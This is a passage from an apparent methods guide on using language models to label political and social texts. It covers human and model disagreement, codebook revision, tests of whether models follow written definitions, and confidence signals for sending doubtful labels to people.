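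Some texts allow two readings. For example, a speaker at the United Nations calls for urgent action on challenges "from climate change to refugees to war and violence", and a researcher wants to know whether the speech presents climate change as a security threat. The speaker may be linking climate change to war or only listing separate problems, and no rule can establish which the speaker meant.

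Annotators also disagree because their backgrounds differ. Xu, Theune and Braun (2024), in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, describe interviews with people who had labelled gang-related tweets. Annotators from the communities in question drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. A text that seems ambiguous to an outsider may be clear to someone who knows the slang.

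A researcher can often find the source of a disagreement by asking the same people to label the disputed text again. Careless errors usually disappear on a second reading, and disagreements caused by a gap in the codebook disappear once someone adds a rule. Any disagreement that remains probably comes from the text or from what the readers know. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, used a rougher filter to select highly contested texts. They required at least two people to disagree with the majority, since a single dissenter may have made a mistake.

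### Whether every text needs one answer

Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement among attentive people can reveal ambiguity in a text or a task. Plank (2022) called it "human label variation" and treated it as a real difference in interpretation. On this view, if three of five people call a post hateful, the 60% is a finding that a majority vote discards. Xu and colleagues point out that the vote can also hide the views of groups with few annotators. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) adds that a classifier trained only on majority labels becomes overconfident about ambiguous cases.

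The opposing view is based on what the labels are for. A political scientist who compares news outlets needs a number for each outlet, and an ordinary regression requires a value for each text. Many codebook rules are also decisions by the researcher. When the codebook classifies tweets about a French election as non-political, an annotator who labels one political has made an error, even if they sincerely disagree.

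Which view is right depends on what the study measures. Researchers need to know how readers split if they are studying reactions to posts, but if they are studying what outlets publish, they need one answer wherever a rule can provide it and a way to report the texts where no rule can. More agreement isn't always better. Annotators told only to look for a keyword would agree almost perfectly, but they would no longer be measuring the concept.

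### Models and people disagree about the same texts

The examples from the British parliament and the United Nations come from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, in which Nakamura, Tan and Yean compared people and models on 14 tasks from published political science studies. They chose one yes-or-no category from each study and drew 100 texts at random. Thirteen of the studies came from three leading journals. The researchers added the fourteenth, on climate security, as a hard case because the concept is specialised and difficult to define.

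The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts without discussing them. Thirteen models used the same codebooks. Seven were open-weight: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B (all 2024), Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and GPT-OSS 20B (all 2025). The other six were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic (2025 and 2026). A further 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from one task.

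The table separates the seven tasks on which the three people agreed at an alpha above 0.4 from the seven on which they did not.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between each model and people, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' agreement with one person when the other two agree | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Models' agreement with one person when the other two disagree | 0.66 | 0.65 |
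| Disagreement between models when people are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement between models when people are split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

For the third and fourth rows, Nakamura and colleagues held out one person's labels and called a text clear if the other two people agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. They then compared the models with the held-out person, and repeated this for each of the three people.

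The drop from 0.89 to 0.66 is evidence against random carelessness as the main cause of disagreement. If people made mistakes equally often on every text, one person's mistakes would be unrelated to how well others labelled the same text, and the models would match the held-out person about equally often on clear and ambiguous texts.

When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third must side with one of them and so belongs to the majority. The figure of 0.66 therefore means that the models matched the majority on about two thirds of the contested texts, whereas a coin toss would match it on half.

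The last two rows use Gini impurity. If *p* is the share of models that answer "yes", it is

2 × p × (1 − p)

Model disagreement here is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the models, with repeats allowed, will differ. It is 0 when all 13 models agree, 0.14 when they split 12 to 1, 0.26 at 11 to 2 and 0.50 at 7 to 6. On the more reliable tasks, the average for texts that divided people was close to an 11-to-2 split. People can therefore disagree about a text even when only one or two models give a different answer from the rest.

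Subject specialists and crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. Five political scientists with doctorates labelled texts from the tasks on climate security and fiscal policy. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts that divided the models least, and 60% of the time on those that divided them most. These figures are rough because each task had only ten texts of each kind. Crowd workers agreed less with the three researchers than the models did, with an alpha of 0.20 against 0.33 on the same samples, half of which were deliberately hard.

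Nakamura and colleagues tested whether six surface features of a text, including length, rare words, negation, hedging and spelling errors, predicted disagreement. Only length was clearly related to disagreement between people, and none of the six was clearly related to disagreement between models. Difficulty probably depends on how a particular text fits a particular category, so a researcher can't find ambiguous texts by filtering for words such as "perhaps".

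Running a single model repeatedly is a less resource-intensive way to find texts that people disagree on, but it works only for some models. Over ten runs at temperature 1, GPT-OSS 20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that people disagreed on and 11% of the others. The two Gemma 3 models rarely changed a label on either kind, so a stable label from them doesn't mean that the text is clear.

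### How strong the human benchmark was

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that annotation quality gives researchers little reason to prefer attentive human coders. The evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the human coders had no training or practice for the tasks. The coders were Nakamura and colleagues themselves. They wrote most of the codebooks from descriptions in the published articles, with help from GPT-5.5, because the original instructions were rarely available.

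Agreement between people had an alpha below 0.4 on half of the tasks, and for emotive rhetoric it was −0.02, no better than chance. A model can easily match people who agree so little, which is a weakness of both this comparison and formal replacement tests. Some of the low scores are due to rare categories. In four tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were "yes", and people agreed on more than 85% of the texts despite an alpha below 0.45. But the researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more often.

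They checked their results on three more studies that had detailed codebooks and labels from the original annotators. One looked for nostalgia in party manifestos. Its original annotators agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.56, and Gemma 3 27B agreed with them at 0.57. Another sorted reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. There, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.64 and 0.67 against the original labels, while the three researchers averaged 0.46. This is good evidence for the strongest models, but it also suggests the researchers were a fairly weak benchmark.

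The study therefore provides good evidence that many of the same texts are hard for both people and models, but it doesn't show that a model labels as well as a trained annotator.

### Revising the codebook

If disagreement comes from gaps in the codebook, filling them should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on records of advice to US presidents during Cold War crises. Annotators decided whether each text was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. The revised codebook defined the political category more fully, explained what to do with mixed texts and included four examples.

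With the revised codebook, alpha between the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement with people rose for most of the recent models, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. It fell for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, possibly because the longer instructions were too complex for such small, older models. A codebook revision therefore needs testing on the model that will do the labelling, as well as on people.

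The gain for the three researchers may be somewhat overstated, because they labelled the same 100 texts twice and one of them wrote the new rules. The crowd workers are a useful check because the researchers randomly assigned them to the old or new codebook. Disagreement among them, measured by Gini impurity, fell from 0.42 to 0.29 on 20 texts. Their agreement with the three researchers rose from 60% to 66%, but this could be due to chance.

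Explicit rules also seemed to help in a separate test of 64 prompt versions on seven open-weight models. Including the classification rules was associated with about 3 points more agreement with people, the largest gain for any of the six prompt components.

A codebook can raise agreement without making the text any clearer. The revised codebook for climate security gives the passage about climate change, refugees and war as an example of the category, but elsewhere the same study presents a nearly identical passage as ambiguous. Annotators can all follow the codebook and answer "yes" while the speaker's meaning remains as uncertain as before. The same is true of a rule to label every unclear text "no". Such a decision can be reasonable, but the researcher should state it, because a different decision would produce a different count.

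### Bounds for texts without a single answer

When texts remain ambiguous after revision, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting the prevalence as a range. The lower bound comes from labelling all of the ambiguous texts "no", and the upper bound from labelling them all "yes". If 40 of 1,000 texts clearly belong to a category, 930 clearly don't and 30 are ambiguous, the prevalence is between 4% and 7%.

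Nobody can read a whole collection to find the ambiguous texts, so the method uses disagreement between models as a first guess and corrects it with a random sample. Each text gets an adjusted ambiguity value:

adjusted value = model guess + (sampled / sampling rate) × (human judgement − model guess)

The guess and the judgement are each 1 for ambiguous and 0 for clear. "Sampled" is 1 if a person has read the text and 0 otherwise.

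Suppose that several models label 10,000 tweets, and the researcher treats the 600 tweets they disagree on most as ambiguous. A majority of the models label 2,200 of the other 9,400 "political". Before any correction, the share of political tweets is between 22% and 28%, depending on how many of the ambiguous tweets are counted as political.

The researcher then reads 200 random tweets, each representing 50 in the collection. Of these, five that divided the models are clear, and three that didn't divide them are ambiguous. The estimated number of ambiguous tweets therefore falls by (5 − 3) × 50 = 100, from 600 to 500.

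The lower bound also changes. If the majority label was "political" for two of the five clear tweets, the count of clearly political tweets rises by 100. If it was "political" for one of the three ambiguous tweets, that count falls by 50. The lower bound becomes 2,250 tweets, or 22.5%. Adding the 500 ambiguous tweets gives an upper bound of 27.5%.

These bounds have a margin of error, because one more ambiguous tweet in the sample would add half a percentage point to the estimated ambiguous share. The calculation also assumes that the majority label is right for every clear tweet, although a fuller version lets the researcher correct wrong labels in the sample. When in doubt, it is safer to call a text ambiguous, because missing ambiguous texts can make the range too narrow, while labelling too many as ambiguous only makes it wider than necessary.

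Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to a regression on 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches. The original study examined whether permanent members of the Security Council and small island states differ from other countries in how often they present climate change as a security issue. Even with the revised codebook, the researchers judged 24 of 200 sampled passages ambiguous. Choosing different defensible labels for such passages could reverse the sign of an estimated effect. A regression on the models' majority labels and one corrected with human labels both gave much narrower intervals than the method did, because they assumed that every passage had one right label.

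However, the bounds are probably too wide for a comparison between groups. The highest estimate for small island states comes from labelling ambiguous passages "yes" mostly when a small island state is speaking and "no" mostly when another country is, which no consistent reader would do. Labelling every country's passages once by a strict rule and once by a lenient one would give a more realistic range.

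### Shared difficulty and different leanings

Annotators can find the same texts hard and still favour opposite labels. In a small example from Ni and colleagues, 20% of people would label a text "yes", while a model gives "yes" a probability of 80%. The variance, p × (1 − p), is 0.16 in both cases, so the model appears exactly as uncertain as the people even though it favours the opposite label.

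If a model labels ambiguous texts differently from people, the count for a category can change greatly. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 texts clearly belong to a category and another 100 are ambiguous. If people label 20% of the ambiguous texts "yes" and the model labels 80% of them "yes", the count is 70 using people's labels and 130 using the model's. The two sets of labels would still agree on about 93% of all texts.

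The models in Nakamura and colleagues' study matched the majority on about two thirds of contested texts, so they did not generally lean the opposite way from people. But that figure is an average over 13 models and seven tasks, so it could hide one model's strong leaning on one category. A researcher can check for this by comparing how often people and the model answer "yes" on the contested texts in the validation sample.

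Models show such leanings when they label emotions. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label 2,000 Reddit comments, each already labelled by three to five people using 28 categories. Llama 3.1 8B (2024), GPT-5.4-mini (2026) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) used "disapproval" too often and underused "neutral" by 12 to 14 percentage points, while Qwen3-8B (2025) overused "neutral" by 16 points. The choice of model could therefore lead two research teams to opposite conclusions about how emotional the same comments are.

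Models can also disagree because they differ in ability. Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2024), in *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds*, found that different models did well on different tasks and languages. If one model handles Croatian badly, it will disagree with the others about texts that any Croatian speaker would find clear. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend excluding weak models before using disagreement to look for ambiguity.

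### Labels as distributions

A text can have a distribution of labels, such as 60% "hateful" and 40% "not hateful", instead of a single label. The distribution records how annotators split, and a classifier can learn from it directly. Xu and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to train a classifier: fine-tuning BERT on the distributions, combining the outputs of several BERT models trained on individual annotators' labels, and doing the same with Llama 2.

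BERT trained directly on the distributions did best on hate speech, where the dataset had 7,000 training texts but didn't identify the annotators. The Llama 2 models did best on abusive messages to chatbots, where the dataset had only 2,501 training texts but identified all eight annotators. Modelling individual viewpoints therefore requires recording who gave each label.

Getting a realistic distribution from a model without such training is harder. Researchers can't simply treat an open-weight model's label probabilities as the split between people. If 60% of people would call a tweet political, a model predicting the majority label can be right to give "political" a probability of 99%.

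Ni and colleagues compared two other ways to predict disagreement on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers, using open-weight models with 8 to 671 billion parameters (2024 and 2025). Asking the model what percentage of people would answer "yes" nearly always worked better than sampling ten answers and counting them. Brief step-by-step reasoning helped ordinary models, but the DeepSeek-R1 models, which are trained to reason at length, did worse than ordinary ones on the most contested texts. In a sample of 40 texts, their reasoning mostly relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that long reasoning mainly determines the final answer and does little to improve the predicted distribution of answers.

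Small encoders trained on thousands of texts, each with several human labels, often did better than language models. On hate speech, the correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.55 for the best encoder and 0.46 for the best language model. On preferences between chatbot answers, however, it was 0.02 for the encoder and 0.23 for the language model.

Inoshita and colleagues found a similar gap for emotions. They measured uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when all answers are the same and rises as they spread over more labels. The correlation between human and model entropy was 0.20 to 0.24 for the four language models, compared with 0.47 for a RoBERTa encoder trained on the same collection of comments. Only three to five people labelled each comment, so the human distributions are rough, which limits how high any of these correlations could be.

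Using more models doesn't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label texts for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the models' votes with the distribution of many human labels for each text. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels. If we estimate that split from a single random human label, the expected squared error is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. Averaging *m* such labels reduces the error to 0.54/*m*.

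By this measure, all 32 models together were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 human labels per text, depending on the task. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise this to no more than 4.0. The models share many biases, which averaging can't remove.

Estimating the distribution of human labels well also takes many labels per text. With five labels per text, a budget of 500 labels covers only 100 tweets. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a tweet political, the share estimated from five of them has a standard error of 22 percentage points. A project that needs only one final label per text will usually gain more by having two people label each of 100 tweets, reading the tweets on which they disagree and adding the missing rules to the codebook. The remaining 300 labels can then be used to test the revised codebook on new tweets.

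## Whether the model follows the written definition

Adding a rule to the codebook helps only if the model applies it. A model can reach the right label by applying the written definition, by relying on the usual meaning of the category's name, or by copying the label of a similar example. All three methods give most texts the same label, so accuracy on a validation sample doesn't show which one the model used.

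Whether a model follows the written definition matters most when a researcher's category departs from everyday usage. In Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues' codebook, for example, tweets about foreign politics do not count as political. Suppose that 2,470 of 10,000 tweets are political under that codebook and another 400 are about foreign politics. A model that labels those 400 "political" and gets everything else right is 96% accurate, but it overcounts political tweets by 16%.

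Many categories in social science are defined differently from one project to another. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) gives the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, excludes labour strikes, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, includes them. Halterman and Keith's 2024 preprint adds a dataset on political violence in Pakistan that excludes all peaceful protests. A model that applied one general meaning of "protest" instead of each project's definition would produce the same count for all three from the same texts. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) reports simulations in which neither a more accurate model nor a later statistical correction was enough to remove the bias from a poorly specified concept.

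### Giving each label another category's definition

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested whether models follow definitions or label names by attaching each definition, unchanged, to a different label. For instance, the definition of a protest might appear under "march". If people had labelled a news report "protest", a model that follows the definitions should then answer "march", while one that relies on label names will still answer "protest".

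The texts came from three datasets that Halterman and Keith prepared: news articles about US protests (8 categories), short reports of political violence in Pakistan (12), and sentences from party manifestos (49). Mistral 7B (2023) labelled 1,000 texts from each dataset under ten rearrangements. The last column shows how often a label picked at random would match the new definition.

| Dataset | New definition | Original label | Another label | Unreadable | Random match |
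|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% | 12.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% | 2.0% |

Mistral matched the new definitions hardly more often than random guessing would, but the definitions did affect its answers. When the prompt contained only the label names, its weighted F1 on the violence reports was 0.44, so a model using the names alone would probably have kept the original label much more often than the 21% of the time that Mistral did. The swapped definitions seem to have moved Mistral away from the original labels, but mostly towards labels that neither the names nor the definitions supported.

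Fine-tuning on human labels made the models more accurate under the normal codebook, but also more likely to give the original labels when the definitions changed. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) on each dataset and repeated the audit. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six cases, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Agreement with the new definitions rose reliably in only one case, by 2 points, and fell in two.

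Fine-tuning rewards the model for matching the labels that people gave, whether or not it used the definition. This does no harm as long as those labels match the codebook. But if the researcher later changes a rule, the fine-tuned model may go on applying the old one.

### Copying from similar examples

Some projects choose different examples for each text. The software converts every text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the labelled texts with the most similar numbers, and puts them in the prompt. Mishra and colleagues used 8 to 20 such examples per prompt. To measure how much the large language model contributed, they also labelled each text with the most common label among its examples. This nearest-neighbour vote uses neither the codebook nor the large model.

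The table gives weighted F1 on the test texts of two datasets. On the third, US protests, examples changed the scores too little for a useful comparison.

| Model and dataset | Codebook only | Codebook and examples | Vote alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, violence | 0.548 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| Mistral 7B, manifestos | 0.404 | 0.551 | 0.515 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, violence | 0.704 | 0.806 | 0.760 |
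| Llama 3.3 70B, manifestos | 0.485 | 0.570 | 0.515 |

On the manifestos, adding examples raised Mistral's score by 0.147 over the codebook-only score. The vote alone scored 0.111 above the codebook-only score, or 75% of that gain. Across both datasets and two sets of texts, the vote achieved 74% to 93% of Mistral's gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from the labels on nearby examples, not from better use of the codebook.

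That range applies only to Mistral. The same calculation for Llama 3.3 70B (2024) gives about 55% on the violence reports and 35% on the manifestos, so the larger model added more of its own. Both models were most useful when the examples had conflicting labels. When the labels all agreed, the vote did at least as well as either model.

Models will also copy wrong labels from the examples in a prompt. Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels in the examples, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", and left the codebook correct. Llama 3.3 70B then gave the other label to 79% of the violence reports it had previously given one of the two. The figure was 20% for US protests and 9% for manifestos, where the prompts had fewer examples. Mistral switched more often than Llama on those two datasets (44% and 26%).

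When the team gave every definition a new label and relabelled the examples to match, Mistral's weighted F1 on the new labels rose from about 0.02 to between 0.49 and 0.70. Copying labels from the examples could explain the whole improvement, because relabelling the examples changes the vote in the same way, and the vote would have scored higher than Mistral on all three datasets. The improvement therefore doesn't show that Mistral learned to follow the new definitions, and anyone who revises a codebook has to relabel the examples as well.

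Projects with few labels will probably gain less from retrieval. Mishra and colleagues had between 4,700 and 20,900 labelled texts to choose from, and a project with 250 will often have no close match for the text being labelled. With randomly chosen examples, Mistral scored 0.64 on the violence reports, about halfway between its scores with no examples and with similar ones. On the manifestos, random examples didn't help.

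### Whether swapped definitions are a fair test

A careful person who saw a codebook define "march" as a protest might assume that someone had mixed up the entries and go by the names instead. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 (2023) declined to answer when given contradictory definitions of whether one sentence follows from another. None of these studies gave swapped codebooks to human annotators, so the models' scores can't be compared with human scores.

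Swap tests are also hard to set up cleanly. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on news reports covering 15 types of political event. With swapped definitions, weighted F1 was only about 0.1. But the original names remained in the instructions, parts of the codebook and the examples of how to answer, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain some of the failure.

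A less demanding test is to replace the names with placeholders such as "LABEL_1", so that nothing contradicts the definitions. The event categories in that study depend on fine distinctions. Announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it as yielding. With short definitions, the models labelled 61% of the reports correctly under the real names, and their weighted F1 with placeholders was 0.57. These small models could therefore achieve most of their performance from the definitions alone. When the names were present, adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised macro F1 from 0.457 to 0.633.

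The most likely explanation for both results is that models use definitions but give more weight to a familiar name when the two conflict. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) supports this, reporting that accuracy fell by 30 points for Mistral 7B and 32 for Llama 3.1 8B when a label contradicted its definition. In the protest data, Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of "protest" and "rally". When they then replaced the category names with neutral identifiers, Mistral's weighted F1 on the swapped definitions rose from 0.22 to 0.48, although the examples in the prompt still followed the original ones.

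Small models also have trouble following rules that don't contradict anything. Halterman and Keith added a note to a category saying that it does not apply if the text discusses an elephant, and they added a sentence about elephants to some texts. The rule is odd, but an annotator would not mistake it for a mix-up. A model passes only if it rejects the category when both the note and the sentence are present and keeps it in the other three combinations. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did poorly on this test.

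Mistral also made errors of this kind with the normal codebook. It labelled a sentence calling for more education spending as support for welfare, although the codebook's welfare category explicitly excludes education. It labelled an article "rally", a word that appeared in its first sentence, although the event fitted the definition of a demonstration.

In the same study, with most of the codebook removed, Mistral scored lower with names and definitions (0.20) than with names alone (0.29). The definitions may not be responsible for the whole difference, because formatting problems could explain part of it. Neither prompt included the reminder to answer with a label only, and removing that reminder from the full codebook had lowered the score by 0.11.

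A model that applies the definitions should assign the same labels regardless of the order of the categories. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the categories in their longer codebook, 21.2% of the labels changed, but accuracy only went from 0.619 to 0.625. A researcher who compared only the accuracy figures would have missed the changes in the labels.

### Definitions that are plausible but wrong

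Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) ran a more realistic test in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*. They asked nine models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 (both 2024), to find toxic messages using definitions borrowed from other datasets. Each definition was a sensible instruction in itself.

Narrow definitions of hate speech lowered the share of messages the models flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points, and a broad definition of toxicity in online games raised it by 13. But the models' reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so researchers can't use it to tell when a definition is wrong for their project.

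The right definition often failed to correct mistakes. When the models had mislabelled a message knowing only the task's name, adding definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts corrected the label 34.8% of the time, and only 21% of the time if the model had been more than 90% confident. Larger models weren't easier to correct. Mistral Small 24B (2025) changed to the right answer in 44% of cases, compared with 30% for Llama 3.3 70B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 72B (2024). Some of the human labels were probably wrong or debatable, which no definition would fix, so the true correction rates may be somewhat higher.

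### Larger and newer models

Mishra and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the reassignment audit, on 200 texts per dataset with a single rearrangement, so its results are less precise than Mistral's. It followed the new definition for 24.5% of the US protest articles and kept the original label for 57%. For the violence reports, the figures were 24.5% and 45%. On the manifestos, it never followed the new definition and kept the original label half the time. Greater size helped somewhat on two of the datasets, but the model still kept the original label more often than it followed the new definition on all three.

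The newest closed models can follow even unnatural redefinitions. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 questions that each gave a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95% (both 2026). The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (2026) did so only 63% of the time, which shows that a recent open-weight model can still fall back on usual meanings. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) reports similar lapses in three leading models on logic problems with redefined operators, though it used only 30 problems. The closed models might still fail the reassignment audit, because a codebook with dozens of categories is much harder to follow than a short question with one redefined word.

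However, no model can follow a definition that isn't in the prompt, and familiar words with special meanings are especially misleading without one. When definitions were left out, GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of Wu and Xiao's questions wrong if they used common words with a special meaning, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words in their usual sense. Asking again often doesn't reveal the problem, as DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated a wrong answer in all ten further attempts 41% of the time.

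Larger open-weight models also respond to the kind of edit researchers actually make. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026), who also worked on the reassignment audit, studied errors by Llama 3.3 70B on the Pakistan violence codebook. Llama often used "assassination" for killings that people had labelled "other". Under the codebook, "assassination" applies when a body is found with bullet wounds, so the model was arguably following the text more literally than the people had.

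Tai and Li changed the rule to require evidence that the attacker had singled out the victim, and defined "other" more clearly. On new texts, F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 with Llama and by 0.05 with the newer Gemma 4 31B (2026). In a second codebook, about politicians claiming credit for European Union decisions, replacing the category names with anonymous codes made little difference to Llama's scores. Both results suggest that a larger model uses the definitions when nothing contradicts them.

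The effect of a codebook edit still depends on the model. Revising the credit-claiming codebook based on Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 for the affected category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029.

None of these studies ran the reassignment audit on an open-weight model released after 2024, so Mistral's figures are a poor estimate of how a current model would perform.

### Checks a project can run

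Before labelling anything, the researcher can ask the model to explain the category in its own words and compare the explanation with the codebook. Casanova and colleagues found that models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for differences between datasets. This correlation is too weak to use for choosing a model, but any codebook rule that the explanation contradicts is worth testing more closely.

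A researcher can reverse the order of the categories and count how many labels change, which takes one extra run and no human labels. Another run with placeholders instead of category names shows how much the model depends on the names, provided the researcher also replaces the names in the instructions and examples. If accuracy falls sharply, a more specific name may help. For instance, "US domestic politics" fits the tweet codebook better than "political".

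The most useful check is to run the model with and without a particular rule on texts that the rule affects. For the rule about foreign politics, the researcher could collect 30 tweets about foreign elections and 30 about American ones. If the model labels 27 of the foreign tweets "political" without the rule and 4 with it, and its labels for the American tweets hardly change, the rule is working. If the model still labels 20 of the foreign tweets "political" with the rule, it is mostly using the everyday meaning of the word. The researcher has to search for these tweets because a random validation sample would contain too few.

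When a check fails, the researcher should read some of the mislabelled texts alongside the codebook. Tai and Li look at five to ten texts for each common type of error. If the codebook clearly supports the human label, the model is wrong, and a different model or fine-tuning may help. If it clearly supports the model's label, the human label needs rechecking. If it supports neither, the codebook needs a clearer rule, or the researcher has to decide what the category covers.

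A project that retrieves similar examples should also score the nearest-neighbour vote on its validation sample. If the vote does as well as the language model, the project can label the remaining texts by vote and save most of the computing time.

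## Combining models and sending doubtful texts to people

If a model labels 10,000 tweets with 90% accuracy, 1,000 of the labels are wrong. A researcher who knew which ones could correct them by reading only those tweets. No method finds exactly those tweets, but several signals show which labels are more likely to be wrong:

- the probability an open-weight model gave the label it chose
- the confidence the model states when the prompt asks for it, such as "90%"
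- whether the label changes when the researcher runs the same prompt again or rewords it
- whether other models give the same label

A model's token probabilities can be accurate while its stated confidence is far too high, or the reverse, so *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers report which measure of confidence they tested.

### How well confidence predicts errors

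Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that labels with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose a model labels a validation sample of 500 texts and its confidence takes only two values.

| Confidence | Labels | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 340 | 85% | 10 points |
| 70% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of labels. Here it is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 points.

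A well-calibrated signal doesn't necessarily help to find errors. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every label a confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which labels to check. To be useful for this, confidence needs to be lower for wrong labels than for right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance.

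In the example, the AUROC is 0.66. Someone who read the 100 low-confidence texts would find 50 of the 110 errors, compared with about 22 in 100 random texts.

Real signals are about this good. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) tested the open-weight Qwen3-32B (2025) on two sets of film reviews, a set of questions sorted by topic, and a set of products matched to searches. The table gives averages over the four datasets. "Cost" in the table means the number of tokens relative to asking for a label alone.

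| Signal | AUROC | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.24 | 1.7 |
| Two best guesses, each with a stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| Agreement among four runs | 0.57 | 0.30 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over four runs | 0.68 | 0.24 | 6.8 |

Stated confidence did slightly better than token probability, but it was coarse. On one set of film reviews, the model stated only eight different values, and more than half were exactly 95%, so there were few possible cut-offs. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of labels left the rest 97.9% accurate, but to reach 98% a researcher would have had to set aside 39.7%.

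With an open-weight model, the researcher can get finer confidence values by weighting each digit by its probability. If the model writes "95%" but the first digit had a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, the adjusted confidence is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 85 = 92%. On the same reviews, this method reached 98% accuracy after setting aside 28.1% of the labels.

When the model reasoned before answering, token probability became almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.53, but stated confidence remained as informative as it was without reasoning. The reasoning probably determines the label before the model writes it, so nearly every label gets a high probability.

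Other studies rank the signals differently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the better signal can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that agreement among four runs ranked first of five methods when they assumed that researchers could choose cut-offs between the few values that occurred, and last when they didn't. Calibration also varies by model, task and prompt (*Beyond Hard Labels*, 2026), so researchers should compare the signals on their own validation sample.

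### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

A label that stays the same on every run can still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 models (2025), with 50 answers per question in each run. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of these consistent answers were wrong. It was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. Labelling tweets is much easier than answering these questions, so the error rate won't apply there.

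Changing the prompt reveals more inconsistency. When Ding shuffled the answer options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini chose the same option in every order for only 35% of them.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CoAnnotating*, found a similar advantage for reworded prompts in text labelling. They asked GPT-3.5 about each text in seven ways, including a true-or-false question, a multiple-choice question and a leading question, and measured how much the answers varied. This variation separated good labels from bad ones better than the variation from repeating one prompt, which gave the same answer every time for most texts. The model's stated confidence was less reliable. On news topics, 94% of the confidence scores were between 0.8 and 1, and on a paraphrase task, labels with higher scores were less accurate.

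### What voting adds

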